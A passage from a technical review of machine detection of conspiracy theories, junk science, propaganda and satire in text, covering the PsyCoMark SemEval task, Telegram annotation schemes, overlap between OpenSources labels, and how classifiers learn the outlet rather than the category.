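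The dataset became the basis of a 2024 competition, described in *Overview of the Oppositional Thinking Analysis PAN Task at CLEF 2024*. *A Counterfactual Graph Approach to Oppositional Narrative Analysis* (Revilla, Fernández-de-Retana and Bilbao-Jayo, 2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.93 with a system that first maps who does what to whom. That score is only slightly better than DeBERTa's average of 0.91 in the original English experiment.

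These results show that a model can tell alleged plots from other criticism given carefully labelled messages, but not how it would handle news. Korenčić and colleagues left out messages that were neither conspiratorial nor critical, so the detector never had to recognise a neutral report or a debunking article. They also do not report keeping each channel's messages together when they divided the data for testing, so the detector may have benefited from training on messages from the same channels it was tested on.

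### Actors, victims and evidence

In PsyCoMark, a 2026 SemEval competition (Task 10), entrants tried to detect conspiracy theories by the parts of their stories. The texts were submission statements from the discussion website Reddit, the short summaries that users write when they post a link or other media. They are not news articles, and none is longer than 1,000 characters. According to PsyCoMark's *Dataset Description*, they come from more than 190 forums, some devoted to conspiracy theories and others of general interest. Native English speakers recruited online annotated them.

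Marhoefer, Suvakovic and colleagues (2026), in *UCSC NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 10*, report that the collection has just over 4,100 texts, of which 35.3% are labelled "yes" (conspiratorial), 46.6% "no" and 18.1% "can't tell". The annotators also marked five roles, which PsyCoMark's *Task Overview* defines. The table shows the marks in two texts from Marhoefer and colleagues. One, labelled "no", is about a report that Germany had secured too many vaccines from the European Union's common supply. The other, labelled "yes", disputes that the financier and sex offender Jeffrey Epstein killed himself.

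| Role | Definition | Vaccine text | Epstein text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | A person or group that acts | "Germany" | "they" |
| Action | What the actor does | "upset" | "under suicide watch" |
| Victim | Whoever suffers harm | "other" (member states) | "Jeffrey" |
| Effect | The consequences | "disproportionately" (large share) | "suicide" |
| Evidence | Claims or proof offered in support | "a" (report) | "It's" (so obvious) |

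All five roles appear in both texts. This is unsurprising, because much ordinary news reports that somebody harmed somebody else and gives a source for the claim. The vaccine text names a government and attributes the accusation to a report, while the Epstein text blames an unnamed "they" who want people to believe a false story. The texts differ in secrecy and in the writer's attitude, neither of which is one of the five roles.

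One of the competition's two parts required a program to find the passages annotators had marked and name their roles. A passage counted as correct if its intersection over union with the annotators' passage, measured in words, was at least 50%. For example, if the annotators marked "the health minister", then "the former health minister" would count because the two passages share three words out of four, but "minister" alone would share only one out of three and would not count.

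Scores were very low. PsyCoMark's *Baselines & Evaluation* gives an F1 of about 0.20 for a simple model. Marhoefer and colleagues scored 0.23 and came seventh. Spanakis and colleagues scored 0.21, within 0.05 of the winner. Marhoefer and colleagues' system had an F1 of 0.37 for actors, 0.28 for victims and between 0.14 and 0.18 for the other roles. It found 68% of the actors, but three quarters of the actors it reported were wrong.

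The marks themselves may be part of the problem. The evidence mark in the vaccine text covers only the word "a", and being under suicide watch is marked as something the plotters did, which it isn't. No program could be expected to reproduce such choices exactly.

The other part of the task was to classify whole texts as conspiratorial or not. *mdok-style at SemEval-2026 Task 10* (Macko, 2026) reproduces an unofficial ranking of 52 submissions. Three had macro F1 scores from 0.86 to 0.89, and 45 of the others scored between 0.72 and 0.80. Those 45 included the systems described in *Team Macaroni at SemEval-2026 Task 10* (Rabehi, Plenk and Han, 2026) and *psy detectives at SemEval-2026 Task 10* (Carabas, Nacu and colleagues, 2026).

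| System | Method | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Macko | Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 0.78 |
| Marhoefer and colleagues | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.77 |
| Rabehi and colleagues | Hybrid system using ModernBERT | 0.76 |
| Carabas and colleagues | Word lists from the marked roles, with RoBERTa and DeBERTa models | 0.75 |
| Spanakis and colleagues | GPT-5.2, prompted to argue both sides | 0.75 |

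Very different methods produced almost the same score. Macko also tried a DeBERTa model with less than half a billion parameters, which reached 0.75. Knowing the roles seems to help a little, since the organisers' simple model improved from 0.63 to 0.67 when it also received the role marks. But Marhoefer and colleagues' detector scored higher than most systems without using the roles.

All these scores leave out texts that the annotators labelled "can't tell", because the official scoring excluded them. Marhoefer and colleagues' classifier had an F1 of 0.67 on their own validation texts, which included that label, and 0.77 in the official test. (Both are averages that give common classes more weight.) The excluded texts are presumably the ambiguous ones, and a detector in everyday use would have to deal with them.

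Spanakis and colleagues designed their system to avoid the Reporter Trap. One copy of GPT-5.2 acts as a prosecutor and looks for signs that the writer endorses a theory, while another acts as a defence lawyer and looks for signs of reporting, debunking or satire. Two more check the literal meaning of the text and the writer's attitude. None of the four is given the others' answers. A fifth copy then acts as judge and answers "no" if the evidence is unclear.

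The system also looks up labelled examples to include in the prompt. It selects some non-conspiratorial texts that contain actors, victims and other marked roles, so that the model cannot rely on the subject alone. This cut the share of non-conspiratorial texts it wrongly flagged from 16% to 8%. Spanakis and colleagues measured this on a development set of only 100 texts, so the improvement may be just a few texts.

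On the same 100 texts, the full system scored 0.79, compared with 0.53 for GPT-5.2 with a single prompt, but it took six times as long and processed nearly eight times as much text. On the official test it scored 0.75, no better than Macko's small DeBERTa model. Irony remained a common source of errors. Spanakis and colleagues suggest that including the rest of the discussion thread would help, because a comment's sarcasm may be obvious only when it is read as a reply.

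### Marking the plan and the secret

Campana Piva and colleagues' scheme covers secrecy, which the SemEval roles do not. Annotators mark two core elements, the plan and the secret, and three optional ones: the people behind the plan, their victims, and any call to action. In the invented message "Officials are poisoning our water and the papers are covering it up. Share this before they delete it", the plan is "poisoning our water" and the secret is "the papers are covering it up". The officials are the people behind the plan, "our" refers to the victims, and "Share this" is the call to action.

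The definition behind the scheme describes a secret plan, but a message needs only one of the two core elements to qualify, which weakens the distinction from ordinary criticism. One example in the prompt quotes a news report about a British government plan to fast-track the sentencing of far-right rioters, and adds a complaint that the government can't do the same with "illegals". The government had announced this plan openly. The complaint is hostile and possibly unfair, but it's hard to see a conspiracy in it.

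Thirteen students annotated 2,077 Telegram messages and labelled 21% of them conspiratorial. Agreement on that label was modest (kappa = 0.41). Agreement on the elements was much higher, at 0.81 for the plan and 0.68 for the secret, but the annotators marked these only in messages they had already labelled conspiratorial. They apparently found it easier to identify the plan in those messages than to decide whether a message was conspiratorial.

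The researchers tested two sizes of Llama 3.3 on these messages. The model with 70 billion parameters had an F1 only about three points higher than the one with 8 billion. Adding examples to the prompt did not improve the overall F1. It raised recall by about 15 points and lowered precision by 9, so the models found more conspiracy theories but also wrongly flagged more messages. That would be a bad tradeoff for a newspaper archive, where most articles aren't conspiratorial. Examples did help the models find the passages that expressed secrecy, raising the F1 for that task by about 16 points.

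They also matched the words in the marked passages to FrameNet, a database that groups words by the situations they describe. The most common group was "Statement", which includes "tell" and "report". The groups for carrying out a plan and for keeping something secret were not among the ten most common. Writers evidently tend to suggest secrecy by casting doubt on official statements, so a detector that searched for words like "secret" and "plot" would miss much of this.

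To test the models on new material, the researchers applied them to messages from 15 other Telegram groups and asked students which outputs were better. The larger model ranked higher in 998 of 1,000 runs of a chess-style rating system, but every run used the same judgements in a different order, so the runs were not independent tests. Agreement among the students on whether these messages were conspiratorial was only 0.23, and a ranking of models doesn't measure how often the better one was right. The study therefore gives little indication of how well the method works on unfamiliar channels.

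### How the language of conspiracy theories changes

A detector trained on current conspiracy theories may not recognise later ones. In *Measuring the Semantic Structure and Evolution of Conspiracy Theories*, Keim, Chandio and colleagues (2026) studied 169.9 million comments posted between 2012 and 2022 on r/politics, Reddit's main forum for American politics. For each of 19 theories, they started with a name, such as "deep state", and found the group of words that people used in contexts similar to that name's. They call this group the name's semantic neighbourhood. The neighbourhood of "illuminati", for example, includes "new world order".

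To check that these neighbourhoods were meaningful, they showed three annotators 1,500 pairs of words or phrases, each with one item from a conspiracy neighbourhood and one from elsewhere, and asked them to pick the conspiratorial one. The annotators were right 61% of the time when the other item was close in meaning to the conspiracy vocabulary and 73% when it was far away, compared with 50% for guessing. The neighbourhoods reflect something people can recognise, but isolated words are weak evidence even in the easiest cases.

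Keim and colleagues then compared three periods. Theories that shootings were staged kept nearly the same meaning while their vocabulary changed, as people applied the story about the Sandy Hook school shooting to later attacks in Parkland and Las Vegas. Some political theories kept the same name but changed their meaning. For example, discussion of Hillary Clinton's emails first touched on many separate grievances and later concentrated on institutional corruption. A fixed list of keywords would miss new versions of the staged-shooting theories and would not distinguish older discussions of the emails from newer ones.

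The forum was chosen because its users often argue against conspiracy theories. The neighbourhoods therefore show what people discuss in connection with a theory, not whether they believe it. A detector built from them would fall into the Reporter Trap.

Language also differs between communities at any one time. Corso, Russo and colleagues (2026) found in *Among Us* that the linguistic signals associated with conspiracy theorists vary across mainstream Reddit forums, and concluded that a single detection method would not work well for all of them. This is another reason not to assume that a detector trained on Reddit or Telegram would work on newspapers.

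### Conspiracy theories in full-length articles

LOCO, a collection of longer texts that Alessandro Miani and colleagues published in 2021, contains 96,743 texts from conspiracy and mainstream websites, about 88 million words. It was the largest collection of its kind when it appeared. Its conspiracy texts focus heavily on deception, power and dominance. But LOCO's texts are labeled by source, so everything from a conspiracy website counts as conspiratorial, including the health articles that can also get the site labeled as junk science. Ludovic Mompelat and colleagues examined the texts more closely in 2022 and found that people had trouble telling conspiracy texts from mainstream ones without a precise definition of expressing belief in a theory.

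Carvalho, Caled and Silva (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Conspiracy Theories and Opinion*, checked every article, but their dataset had only 81. They chose 27 conspiracy articles from five Portuguese websites and matched them with 27 news articles and 27 opinion pieces on similar subjects. Twelve readers then classified all the articles without seeing where they came from. So did ChatGPT 3.5 and InfoRadar, a classifier built for Portuguese media.

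ChatGPT recognised only 44% of the conspiracy articles, doing slightly better than InfoRadar but worse than the readers. When the programs misclassified a conspiracy article, they usually labelled it opinion, whereas the readers tended to label it news. ChatGPT's result is from early 2023, so it is weak evidence of how current models would perform. ChatGPT also received shortened versions of articles that exceeded its length limit. Conspiracy articles were on average three times as long as news articles, so some of the evidence may have been cut.

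The readers' answers suggest which features are worth looking for. The table gives the share of answers in which they noticed each one.

| Feature | News | Opinion | Conspiracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret society or group | 3% | 7% | 60% |
| Malevolent forces behind events | 9% | 14% | 76% |
| Personal attacks | 15% | 35% | 81% |
| "Us" against "them" | 9% | 25% | 35% |
| Citations | 88% | 50% | 51% |

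Citations do not separate conspiracy theories from opinion, and hostility between groups does so only weakly. Mention of a secret group is a much better clue. However, this clue fits the neutral definition of a conspiracy theory, and Carvalho and colleagues' news articles did not include a separate set of investigations into real plots. Readers would presumably also notice a secret group in a good article about Watergate, and would have to judge the evidence for it.

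## How much the categories overlap

More than half of the junk science websites in the OpenSources list are also conspiracy websites. Anyone who trains a separate detector for each category has to decide what to do with articles from these sites. When a detector confuses two categories, the cause may be the articles, the definitions or the labels.

### Measuring the overlap

Subbiah and colleagues used the overlap coefficient. For two sets of websites, A and B, it is

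|A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|),

the number of sites in both sets divided by the size of the smaller set. It is 0 if the sets share nothing and 1 if the smaller set lies entirely inside the larger one.

Zimdars's document, *False, Misleading, Clickbait-y, and/or Satirical "News" Sources*, lists 63 sites tagged junk science and 202 tagged conspiracy, counting repeated entries once. Of these, 34 have both tags, so the overlap coefficient is 34/63, or 0.54. Subbiah and colleagues give 0.5396, the same fraction truncated to four decimal places. They evidently calculated it from the whole list, although they trained on only some of the sites.

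The Jaccard index, a more common measure, divides the shared sites by all the sites in either set. Here it is 34/(63 + 202 − 34), or 0.147. It is much lower because there are over three times as many conspiracy sites as junk science sites. Even if every junk science site also had the conspiracy tag, the Jaccard index would be only 63/202, or 0.31.

The overlap is lopsided, which neither measure shows. While 54% of junk science sites have the conspiracy tag, only 17% of conspiracy sites have the junk science tag. Audience overlap can be lopsided too. *Propagation from Deceptive News Sources* (Glenski, Weninger and Volkova, 2018) studied 11 million tweets and found that users who interacted with clickbait and conspiracy sources were likely to share propaganda too, but not the other way around. Audience size probably explains part of this. In the paper's data, 35,799 users retweeted conspiracy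 sources and 233,799 retweeted propaganda sources. Even if all the conspiracy retweeters had also retweeted propaganda, they would have been only 15% of the propaganda retweeters.

The table gives the overlap for six pairs of OpenSources tags.

| Tags | Sites with both | Sites in the smaller group | Overlap coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junk science and conspiracy | 34 | 63 | 0.54 |
| Hate and conspiracy | 16 | 41 | 0.39 |
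| Junk science and clickbait | 12 | 63 | 0.19 |
| Satire and fake | 24 | About 127 | 0.19 |
| Clickbait and conspiracy | 11 | 96 | 0.11 |
| Satire and conspiracy | 3 | About 127 | 0.02 |

OpenSources has no propaganda tag, but more than a third of the conspiracy sites also have its nearest equivalent, extreme bias.

These figures are for websites, and the categories could overlap more or less in individual articles. A site might publish one article promoting a miracle cure and another claiming that a shooting was staged, without combining the two categories in either. Each entry also has room for only three tags, so the list probably misses some overlaps.

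### The same outlets under different labels

Different lists also give the same outlet different labels. *Truth of Varying Shades*, by Rashkin, Choi and colleagues, collected articles from seven unreliable websites and labelled each site as satire, hoax or propaganda, following a US News & World Report list. The project's University of Washington web page, *Fact Checking*, lists two propaganda sources, Natural News with 15,580 articles and "Activist Report" with 17,869. "Activist Report" is almost certainly Activist Post, since Rashkin and colleagues use that name for one of their examples and Activist Post was on the US News list.

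Volkova, Shaffer and colleagues (2017) labelled Twitter accounts in *Separating Facts from Fiction*. They took their propaganda accounts from PropOrNot, a group that lists outlets it accuses of echoing Russian propaganda, and the other suspicious accounts from the site Fake News Watch.

| Outlet | OpenSources | Rashkin and colleagues | Volkova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural News | Junk science, conspiracy | Propaganda | Not given as an example |
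| Activist Post | Conspiracy | Propaganda | Propaganda |
| chronicle.su | Satire | Not included | Clickbait |
| DC Gazette | Fake | Hoax | Hoax |
| ClickHole | Satire | Satire | Satire |

The DC Gazette's labels differ only in wording, but the first three outlets' labels differ in meaning. If a detector trained on OpenSources correctly recognises a Natural News article as junk science, that would be an error under Rashkin and colleagues' labels.

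The labels also affect what a classifier learns. The words that Rashkin and colleagues' classifier associated most strongly with propaganda included "truth", "freedom", "syria" and "vaccines". All its propaganda training articles came from Activist Post. With OpenSources labels, a classifier trained on the same articles would have associated "vaccines" with conspiracy theories instead.

Activist Post rejected the propaganda label in *Establishment media declares war on their competition as "fake news"* (2016). It objected that the US News list groups together satire, hoaxes and propaganda, which the site considers unrelated, and argued that propaganda usually comes from a state. Rashkin and colleagues define propaganda as misleading readers so that they believe a political or social agenda, and this definition doesn't require a state. The two sides may well disagree about Activist Post's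 honesty, but they also use the word differently.

A missing category can have a similar effect. Glenski and colleagues gave each source one of five labels: trusted, clickbait, conspiracy, propaganda or disinformation. Their example of propaganda is a tweet claiming that new nuclear power plants will make global warming worse, and their example of disinformation is a tweet about a cholesterol and statins "con". Both would fit Subbiah and colleagues' definition of junk science, but Glenski and colleagues had no such category, so the tweets fell under other labels.

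### How overlap spoils negative examples

When categories overlap, some of a detector's negative examples actually belong to the category it is meant to detect. The harm depends on how many of these examples there are.

Suppose a junk science detector is trained on 2,500 positive examples, 300 of which describe a cure that officials are supposedly hiding. Its negative examples come from conspiracy websites, and 600 of those also describe hidden cures. If the detector cannot distinguish the two groups, the score that best fits the labels is the share of these articles labeled positive, 300/900, or 33%. A detector that flagged articles scoring above 50% would then reject every article about a hidden cure, including the 300 positive training examples. With only 150 such articles among the negative examples, the score would be 300/450, or 67%, so the detector would still flag them but with less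 confidence.

As a precaution, Subbiah and colleagues excluded negative examples from any website that had the positive tag, but they recognised that this wasn't enough. The tags describe someone's overall impression of a website, so a site with only the conspiracy tag may still publish some junk science. This is more likely because sites that publish one so often publish the other.

### The 0.15 cutoff

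Subbiah and colleagues therefore also dropped a whole class from a detector's negative examples if that class had an overlap coefficient above 0.15 with the detector's own category. This left the following classes, in addition to average news.

| Detector | Classes used as negative examples | Classes dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Clickbait | Conspiracy, hate speech, propaganda, satire | Junk science |
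| Junk science | Hate speech, propaganda, satire | Clickbait, conspiracy |
| Hate speech | Clickbait, junk science, satire | Conspiracy, propaganda |
| Conspiracy | Clickbait, satire | Junk science, hate speech, propaganda |
| Propaganda | Clickbait, junk science, satire | Conspiracy, hate speech |
| Satire | All five others | None |

With the Jaccard index and the same cutoff, conspiracy articles would have stayed among the junk science detector's negative examples, because their score of 0.147 is just below 0.15. A one-way measure would arguably suit the detector better than either the Jaccard index or the overlap coefficient, because the concern is how many clickbait sites publish junk science. Only 12 of the 96 clickbait sites (12.5%) have the junk science tag. The overlap coefficient is 0.19 because it divides those 12 by the number of junk science sites instead.

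The cutoff came from experiments on the validation set, which had website labels like the training set. A cutoff that makes website labels easier to predict may not make the detector agree more with people who have read the articles.

The main drawback of dropping classes is that the detectors are not trained on the hardest distinctions. The junk science detector's training data contains no conspiracy articles labelled "not junk science", so the detector could learn to treat talk of cover-ups as a sign of bad science. Subbiah and colleagues also left out websites labelled only with uninformative terms such as "bias" or "political". This was a sensible way to keep the classes clean, but it left the propaganda detector with little training in distinguishing propaganda from ordinary partisan news.

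The conspiracy detector had the most classes left out of its negative examples, which may help explain why it flagged many articles that students had not labelled as conspiracy theories. On the 506 articles the students labelled, the BERT version found 60% of those they had called conspiracy theories. But its intersection over union was only 0.19, which implies that the students had given that label to only about a fifth of the articles it flagged. The website tags found fewer conspiracy articles (40%) but were right about half the time. Propaganda sources supplied 220 of the 506 articles, and the detector may have flagged many of these because it had never seen propaganda as a negative example. The students also left out some labels that would have fitted, so some of the flags that look wrong may have been right.

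A compromise would be to drop the overlapping classes but add back a few hundred of their articles that people had read and labelled. For example, political conspiracy theories with no scientific claims could serve as negative examples for the junk science detector. Labelling these articles would take far less work than labelling a whole training set, and they would add training examples where the detector most needs them.

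### Three causes of confusion

When a detector confuses two categories, the article may belong to both, the definitions may coincide, or a label may be wrong. Multi-label classification solves only the first problem.

One article in Subbiah and colleagues' collection belongs to several categories. It claims that "global elitists" know a great war is coming and that the media are waiting for an incident to start it. Its website, infiniteunknown.net, has only the conspiracy tag, but the annotators marked passages as conspiracy theory, political bias and propaganda, and only a multi-label system could assign all three.

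Multi-label training, however, needs a yes or no for every category, and few datasets provide one. Subbiah and colleagues asked the students to label about one to three features per article, so a missing label does not mean the feature is absent. A student marked only negative sentiment in an article about detained migrant children that compared the outcry to "atrocity porn". The detector labelled it propaganda, which the researchers also considered reasonable. If a program treats every missing label as a "no", it will again learn from examples wrongly marked as negative, even if it can give an article several labels.

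Propaganda and political bias are hard to separate because their definitions are nearly the same. The students' instructions defined political bias as angling information toward "a particular political cause or perspective", and propaganda as promoting one. It is hard to think of an article that does one without the other. The students found propaganda in 198 articles and political bias in 181, compared with 220 and 35 under the main website labels. Allowing both labels on an article would avoid some errors, but the second label would add almost no information. Merging the two categories would be better, as would narrowing one of them, for example by reserving "propaganda" for organised campaigns. Subbiah and colleagues left political bias out of their detectors because its relation to harmful agendas needed more study, so they didn't have to solve this problem.

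Some labels are wrong. PropOrNot withdrew five sites from its list, *An Initial Set of Sites That Reliably Echo Russian Propaganda* (2016), after talking to their operators. One was nutritionfacts.org, which has the "reliable" tag in OpenSources. Volkova and colleagues did their own check of PropOrNot's accounts, but they required only one sign of propaganda, and trying to persuade counted as a sign, so any newspaper's opinion page would qualify.

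People who label articles by reading them also make mistakes. Subbiah and colleagues give an example of a passage marked as a conspiracy theory, which says that some American cities shield "illegals" from deportation. The wording is partisan, but the passage mentions no secret group, and these cities generally announce their policies. Neither multi-class nor multi-label classification can correct an error like this.

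A double tag can also mean that whoever chose it was unsure. OpenSources defines fake news sites partly as ones that entirely fabricate information, which would include The Onion if taken literally. But The Onion and about 100 other satire sites have only the satire tag. The 24 satire sites that also have the fake tag may be ones whose satire is hard to recognise, or hoax sites that call themselves satirical. Their tags might be more accurately read as "satire or fake", but a multi-label program would learn them as "satire and fake".

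To find out which problem is most common, researchers could have people read a sample of articles whose categories a detector confuses and answer a separate yes-or-no question about each category. If many articles got two yeses, that would support multi-label classification. If nearly every article that got a yes for one category also got a yes for the other, the definitions would probably need work. If readers kept rejecting the original label, the money would be better spent on relabelling.

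### Sorting into several categories at once

Most of the detectors described so far make a single yes-or-no decision. Volkova and colleagues built a system that sorts suspicious tweets into propaganda, hoaxes, satire and clickbait. They collected 65,792 such tweets over two weeks around the March 2016 Brussels bombings and gave each the label of the account it mentioned or retweeted.

| Category | Accounts | Tweets |
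|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 99 | 56,721 |
| Hoax | 8 | 4,549 |
| Satire | 9 | 3,156 |
| Clickbait | 18 | 1,366 |

Propaganda made up 86% of the tweets, so always predicting it would give 86% accuracy but a macro F1 of only 0.23. Logistic regression on word counts reached a macro F1 of 0.48. A neural network that processed the words in order reached 0.63, and 0.71 when it was also given the other accounts the tweets mentioned. The wording therefore separates the categories to some extent, and the mentions also help. However, with only eight hoax accounts and nine satire accounts, the mentions may have helped the network recognise particular accounts.

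Volkova and colleagues also gave the network counts of features such as hedges, emotional words and moral language. These raised its accuracy at separating suspicious tweets from verified news from 78% to 93%, but did not improve its macro F1 on the four categories. The features were apparently of little use for telling one kind of unreliable source from another. Propaganda, hoaxes and clickbait were the most alike in these features. Satire stood out, with more hedges and subjective words than the others, although Horne and Adalı had found that fake news resembles satire.

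Schlicht, Sezerer and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Commonsense Knowledge on Classifying False News and Determining Checkworthiness of Claims*, tried to remove the overlap before training. They sorted articles into satire, conspiracy, propaganda, neutral, left-leaning and right-leaning news, again by source. They left out satire sources that also belonged to another class, such as the humour section of The New Yorker, and kept propaganda sources only if Media Bias/Fact Check gave no other reason to distrust them.

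The categories were still hard to separate. On 8,435 articles that Reddit users had shared, a fine-tuned BERT model had an F1 of 0.76 for satire from publishers not in its training data, but only 0.43 for conspiracy and 0.23 for propaganda. It mostly misclassified propaganda as right-leaning news, on which its F1 was also 0.23. Choosing sources with a single label removed the overlap from the labels but not from the articles, which can be both propaganda and right-leaning. The model could therefore be marked wrong for predicting a category that also fit the article.

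### Training on related tasks together

Overlap might also help detection. If clickbait and biased reporting share features such as emotional language, a program that learns to recognise one might get better at recognising the other. Lee, Li and colleagues tested this in *On Unifying Misinformation Detection* (2021) by training a model called UnifiedM2 on four tasks: finding political bias in sentences, fake news among articles, false rumours among tweets, and clickbait among headlines.

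Lee and colleagues trained one RoBERTa model on four tasks, giving each task its own small output layer. They adjusted the shared model to reduce the total error across all four tasks. They used the smaller datasets more often so that the 19,538 clickbait headlines would not outweigh the 1,627 fake news articles. They then retrained the output layers one task at a time.

Compared with a separate RoBERTa model for each task, joint training raised F1 from 0.869 to 0.925 for rumours, from 0.655 to 0.702 for bias and from 0.774 to 0.787 for clickbait. F1 for fake news fell slightly, from 0.749 to 0.739. Different combinations of tasks were also tested to see which helped with rumours.

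| Tasks trained together with rumours | F1 on rumours |
|---|---|
| None | 0.869 |
| Fake news | 0.787 |
| Bias | 0.854 |
| Clickbait | 0.878 |
| Fake news and clickbait | 0.878 |
| Bias and clickbait | 0.905 |
| Fake news, bias and clickbait | 0.925 |

Fake news detection seems closest in meaning to detecting false rumours, since both concern whether a story is true, but pairing the two hurt rumour detection the most. Lee and colleagues suggest that the format of the text mattered more than this similarity. Clickbait headlines and rumour tweets are both short and sensational, while fake news articles are long and mix formal with sensational writing. The model's input was also limited to the first 128 tokens of each text, which covers little more than an article's opening. Yet adding fake news to the other two tasks helped, which Lee and colleagues attribute to more varied training data.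 The rumour dataset has only 1,705 tweets, so some of the smaller differences in the table may be chance.

Joint training also helped with propaganda, which was not among the four tasks. Lee and colleagues gave the model a new output layer and 50 labelled sentences from Da San Martino and colleagues' 2019 corpus. Its macro F1 was 0.73, compared with 0.56 for RoBERTa without any training on misinformation and an average of 0.66 for the four single-task models. With only 10 sentences, the joint model scored 0.56, the same as the single-task average. Comparing it with an average may overstate the benefit of joint training, because the model trained only on political bias, probably the closest task to propaganda, may have done better than the other three.

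Schlicht and colleagues had mixed results when they paired news classification with a less closely related task. They trained BERT to sort news and answer multiple-choice common-sense questions at the same time, on the theory that false news works by sounding plausible. On publishers not seen in training, macro F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.47 for the articles from Reddit but did not change significantly on a second dataset, where it was about 0.32 with or without the added task.

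Separate output layers also help when categories overlap. In UnifiedM2, each output layer learns only from its own dataset, so a clickbait headline never serves as a negative example of political bias, and nobody has to decide which other categories to exclude from the negative examples. After training, one could run all four layers on the same text and get several labels, although Lee and colleagues used only the layer for the task they were testing. A junk science layer would still need its own negative examples, and conspiracy articles without junk science would be among the most useful.

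## Whether classifiers learn the category or the outlet

If every satirical article in a training set comes from The Onion and every other article comes from a newspaper, a classifier can get a perfect score by recognising The Onion, without learning anything about satire. The outlet is a confounder, a property that accompanies a category in the training data without being part of it. Labelling articles by the website they came from makes this shortcut available for every category.

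Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, measured how well a classifier can perform by recognising the outlet. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on articles from websites rated reliable or unreliable, then randomly shuffled the ratings among the websites and trained the model again. Because the shuffled labels were unrelated to reliability, the model could predict them only by memorising which site had which label.

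| Test | RoBERTa, headline and article | Logistic regression, headline only |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar websites, real labels | 96.9% | 77.5% |
| Familiar websites, shuffled labels | 95.0% | 66.3% |
| New websites, real labels | 80.4% | 67.2% |

RoBERTa was almost as accurate with meaningless labels as with real ones, so a score of 97% on websites used in training is no evidence that a program has learned anything about reliability. On new websites, its accuracy ranged from below 60% to above 90%, depending on which sites the researchers kept out of training. Guessing would score 50%. RoBERTa was most accurate on sites whose articles resembled those of training sites with the same label.

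Many researchers still test classifiers only on websites the classifiers saw in training. McElroy, de Oliveira and Brogly (2025), in *Classification of worldwide news articles by perceived quality, 2018-2024*, trained several models on 1.4 million articles from 579 rated websites. The best was 87.4% accurate, but articles from the same website could appear in both the training and test data, so the score doesn't show how well the model would do on a new site.

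### How a text reveals its outlet

Deleting an outlet's name from its articles removes only the most obvious clue to their source. The table gives examples of other clues from Zhou and colleagues, Verhoeven and colleagues, and McHardy, Adel and Klinger (2019) in *Adversarial Training for Satire Detection*.

| Clue | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Names | "SPIEGEL" is the fifth most common word in *Der Spiegel* | McHardy and colleagues |
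| House style | The satirical site Der Postillon credits stories to "dpo", a parody of the German news agency dpa | McHardy and colleagues |
| Topic | "Brad", "Pitt" and "Jenner" indicate unreliable news in a collection based on fact-checks | Zhou and colleagues |
| Date | "2018" indicates reliable news in the same collection | Zhou and colleagues |
| Length | German satirical articles average 269 words and newspaper articles 663 | McHardy and colleagues |
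| Scraping residue | Bylines and requests for donations remain in the text | Verhoeven and colleagues |

Some of these clues partly reflect the category itself. Satirical stories may be short, for example, because a joke is hard to sustain. But a detector that relies on length will miss long satirical stories.

### Four categories from eight sources

Rashkin and colleagues tried to prevent their classifier from learning the outlet by testing it on outlets that were not in the training data. They arranged news by the author's intent and the quality of the information, much as Tandoc and colleagues did a year later. Trusted news and satire do not aim to deceive, though satire is invented. Hoaxes, which are mostly invented, and propaganda, which mixes truth, falsehood and ambiguity, both aim to deceive.

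| Category | Source | Articles | Average words | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Gigaword, a newswire collection | 13,995 | 541 | Both, with different news agencies |
| Satire | The Onion | 14,170 | 350 | Training |
| Satire | The Borowitz Report | 627 | 250 | Test |
| Satire | ClickHole | 188 | 303 | Test |
| Hoax | American News | 6,914 | 204 | Training |
| Hoax | DC Gazette | 5,133 | 582 | Test |
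| Propaganda | Activist Post | 17,869 | 1,169 | Training |
| Propaganda | Natural News | 15,580 | 857 | Test |

Rashkin and colleagues first compared the language of the categories. Swear words appeared seven times as often in unreliable articles as in trusted ones, "you" almost seven times as often, and numbers less than half as often. They describe these figures as average counts per article, apparently without adjusting for length. The unreliable articles were about a third longer on average, so length alone could explain the smaller differences, such as 17% more superlatives, but not the lower count of numbers.

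They then trained a form of logistic regression on sequences of one to three words, using about 20,000 articles. The model reached an F1 of 0.91 on held-out articles from the training outlets and 0.65 on about 3,000 articles from the other outlets. Random guessing would score 0.26. So some of what the model learned carried over to new outlets, but far less than the first score suggests.

Its most telling words show why. For satire they included "reportedly" and "confirmed", which are used to parody news reporting and could help identify satire from any site. For trusted news they included "washington" and "on monday", which are more typical of agency reports than of a trusted magazine. "Breaking" indicated a hoax, as did "liberals" and "trump", the favourite subjects of American News. Besides the political words mentioned earlier, "youtube" indicated propaganda, probably because Activist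 Post often linked to videos.

Each unreliable category had only one training outlet, so the training data gave no way to separate features of the category from features of the outlet. Testing on new outlets revealed this problem but could not fix it. For example, the hoaxes in the training data were much shorter than trusted articles, but those in the test were slightly longer than the average trusted article.

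### Testing on articles that people had checked

Torabi Asr and Taboada (2018), in *The Data Challenge in Misinformation Detection*, trained a word-count classifier on the same data. It did better than the original, with an F1 of 0.96 on familiar outlets and 0.75 on new ones. They then applied it to three collections of articles that people had assessed one by one.

The first had 360 articles, half satire and half legitimate news on matching topics. The classifier labelled more of the satirical articles as satire, but overall it distributed its labels in much the same way for both halves. It had apparently relied on the usual differences in topic between satire and newspapers, which the matching removed.

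The second had 1,380 articles about the 2016 US election, which BuzzFeed's fact-checkers had rated for truth. The classifier's most common label was "hoax", even for the articles rated mostly true. This is probably because its hoax examples came from a site that wrote constantly about Trump and liberals, so any election story resembled them.

The classifier did better on 145 articles on varied subjects, which had spread claims that the fact-checking site Snopes checked. It labelled false articles as hoaxes or propaganda more often than it did true ones. So subjects and wording that are common on disreputable sites give some indication that an article is false, as long as the true and false articles aren't about the same thing.

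Only the satire collection tested the category the classifier had learned. The other two tested whether articles were true, and propaganda can be true. The classifier's poor results on the election articles therefore don't all count against it as a propaganda detector, but labeling so many mostly true articles as hoaxes clearly counts against it.

### Training a detector to ignore the publisher

McHardy and colleagues tried to train a satire classifier that doesn't rely on recognizing the publisher. Their German collection has 320,219 articles from four newspapers and 9,643 from 11 satirical publications. A neural network converts each article into features. One output layer uses these features to predict whether the article is satire, and another to predict its publisher.

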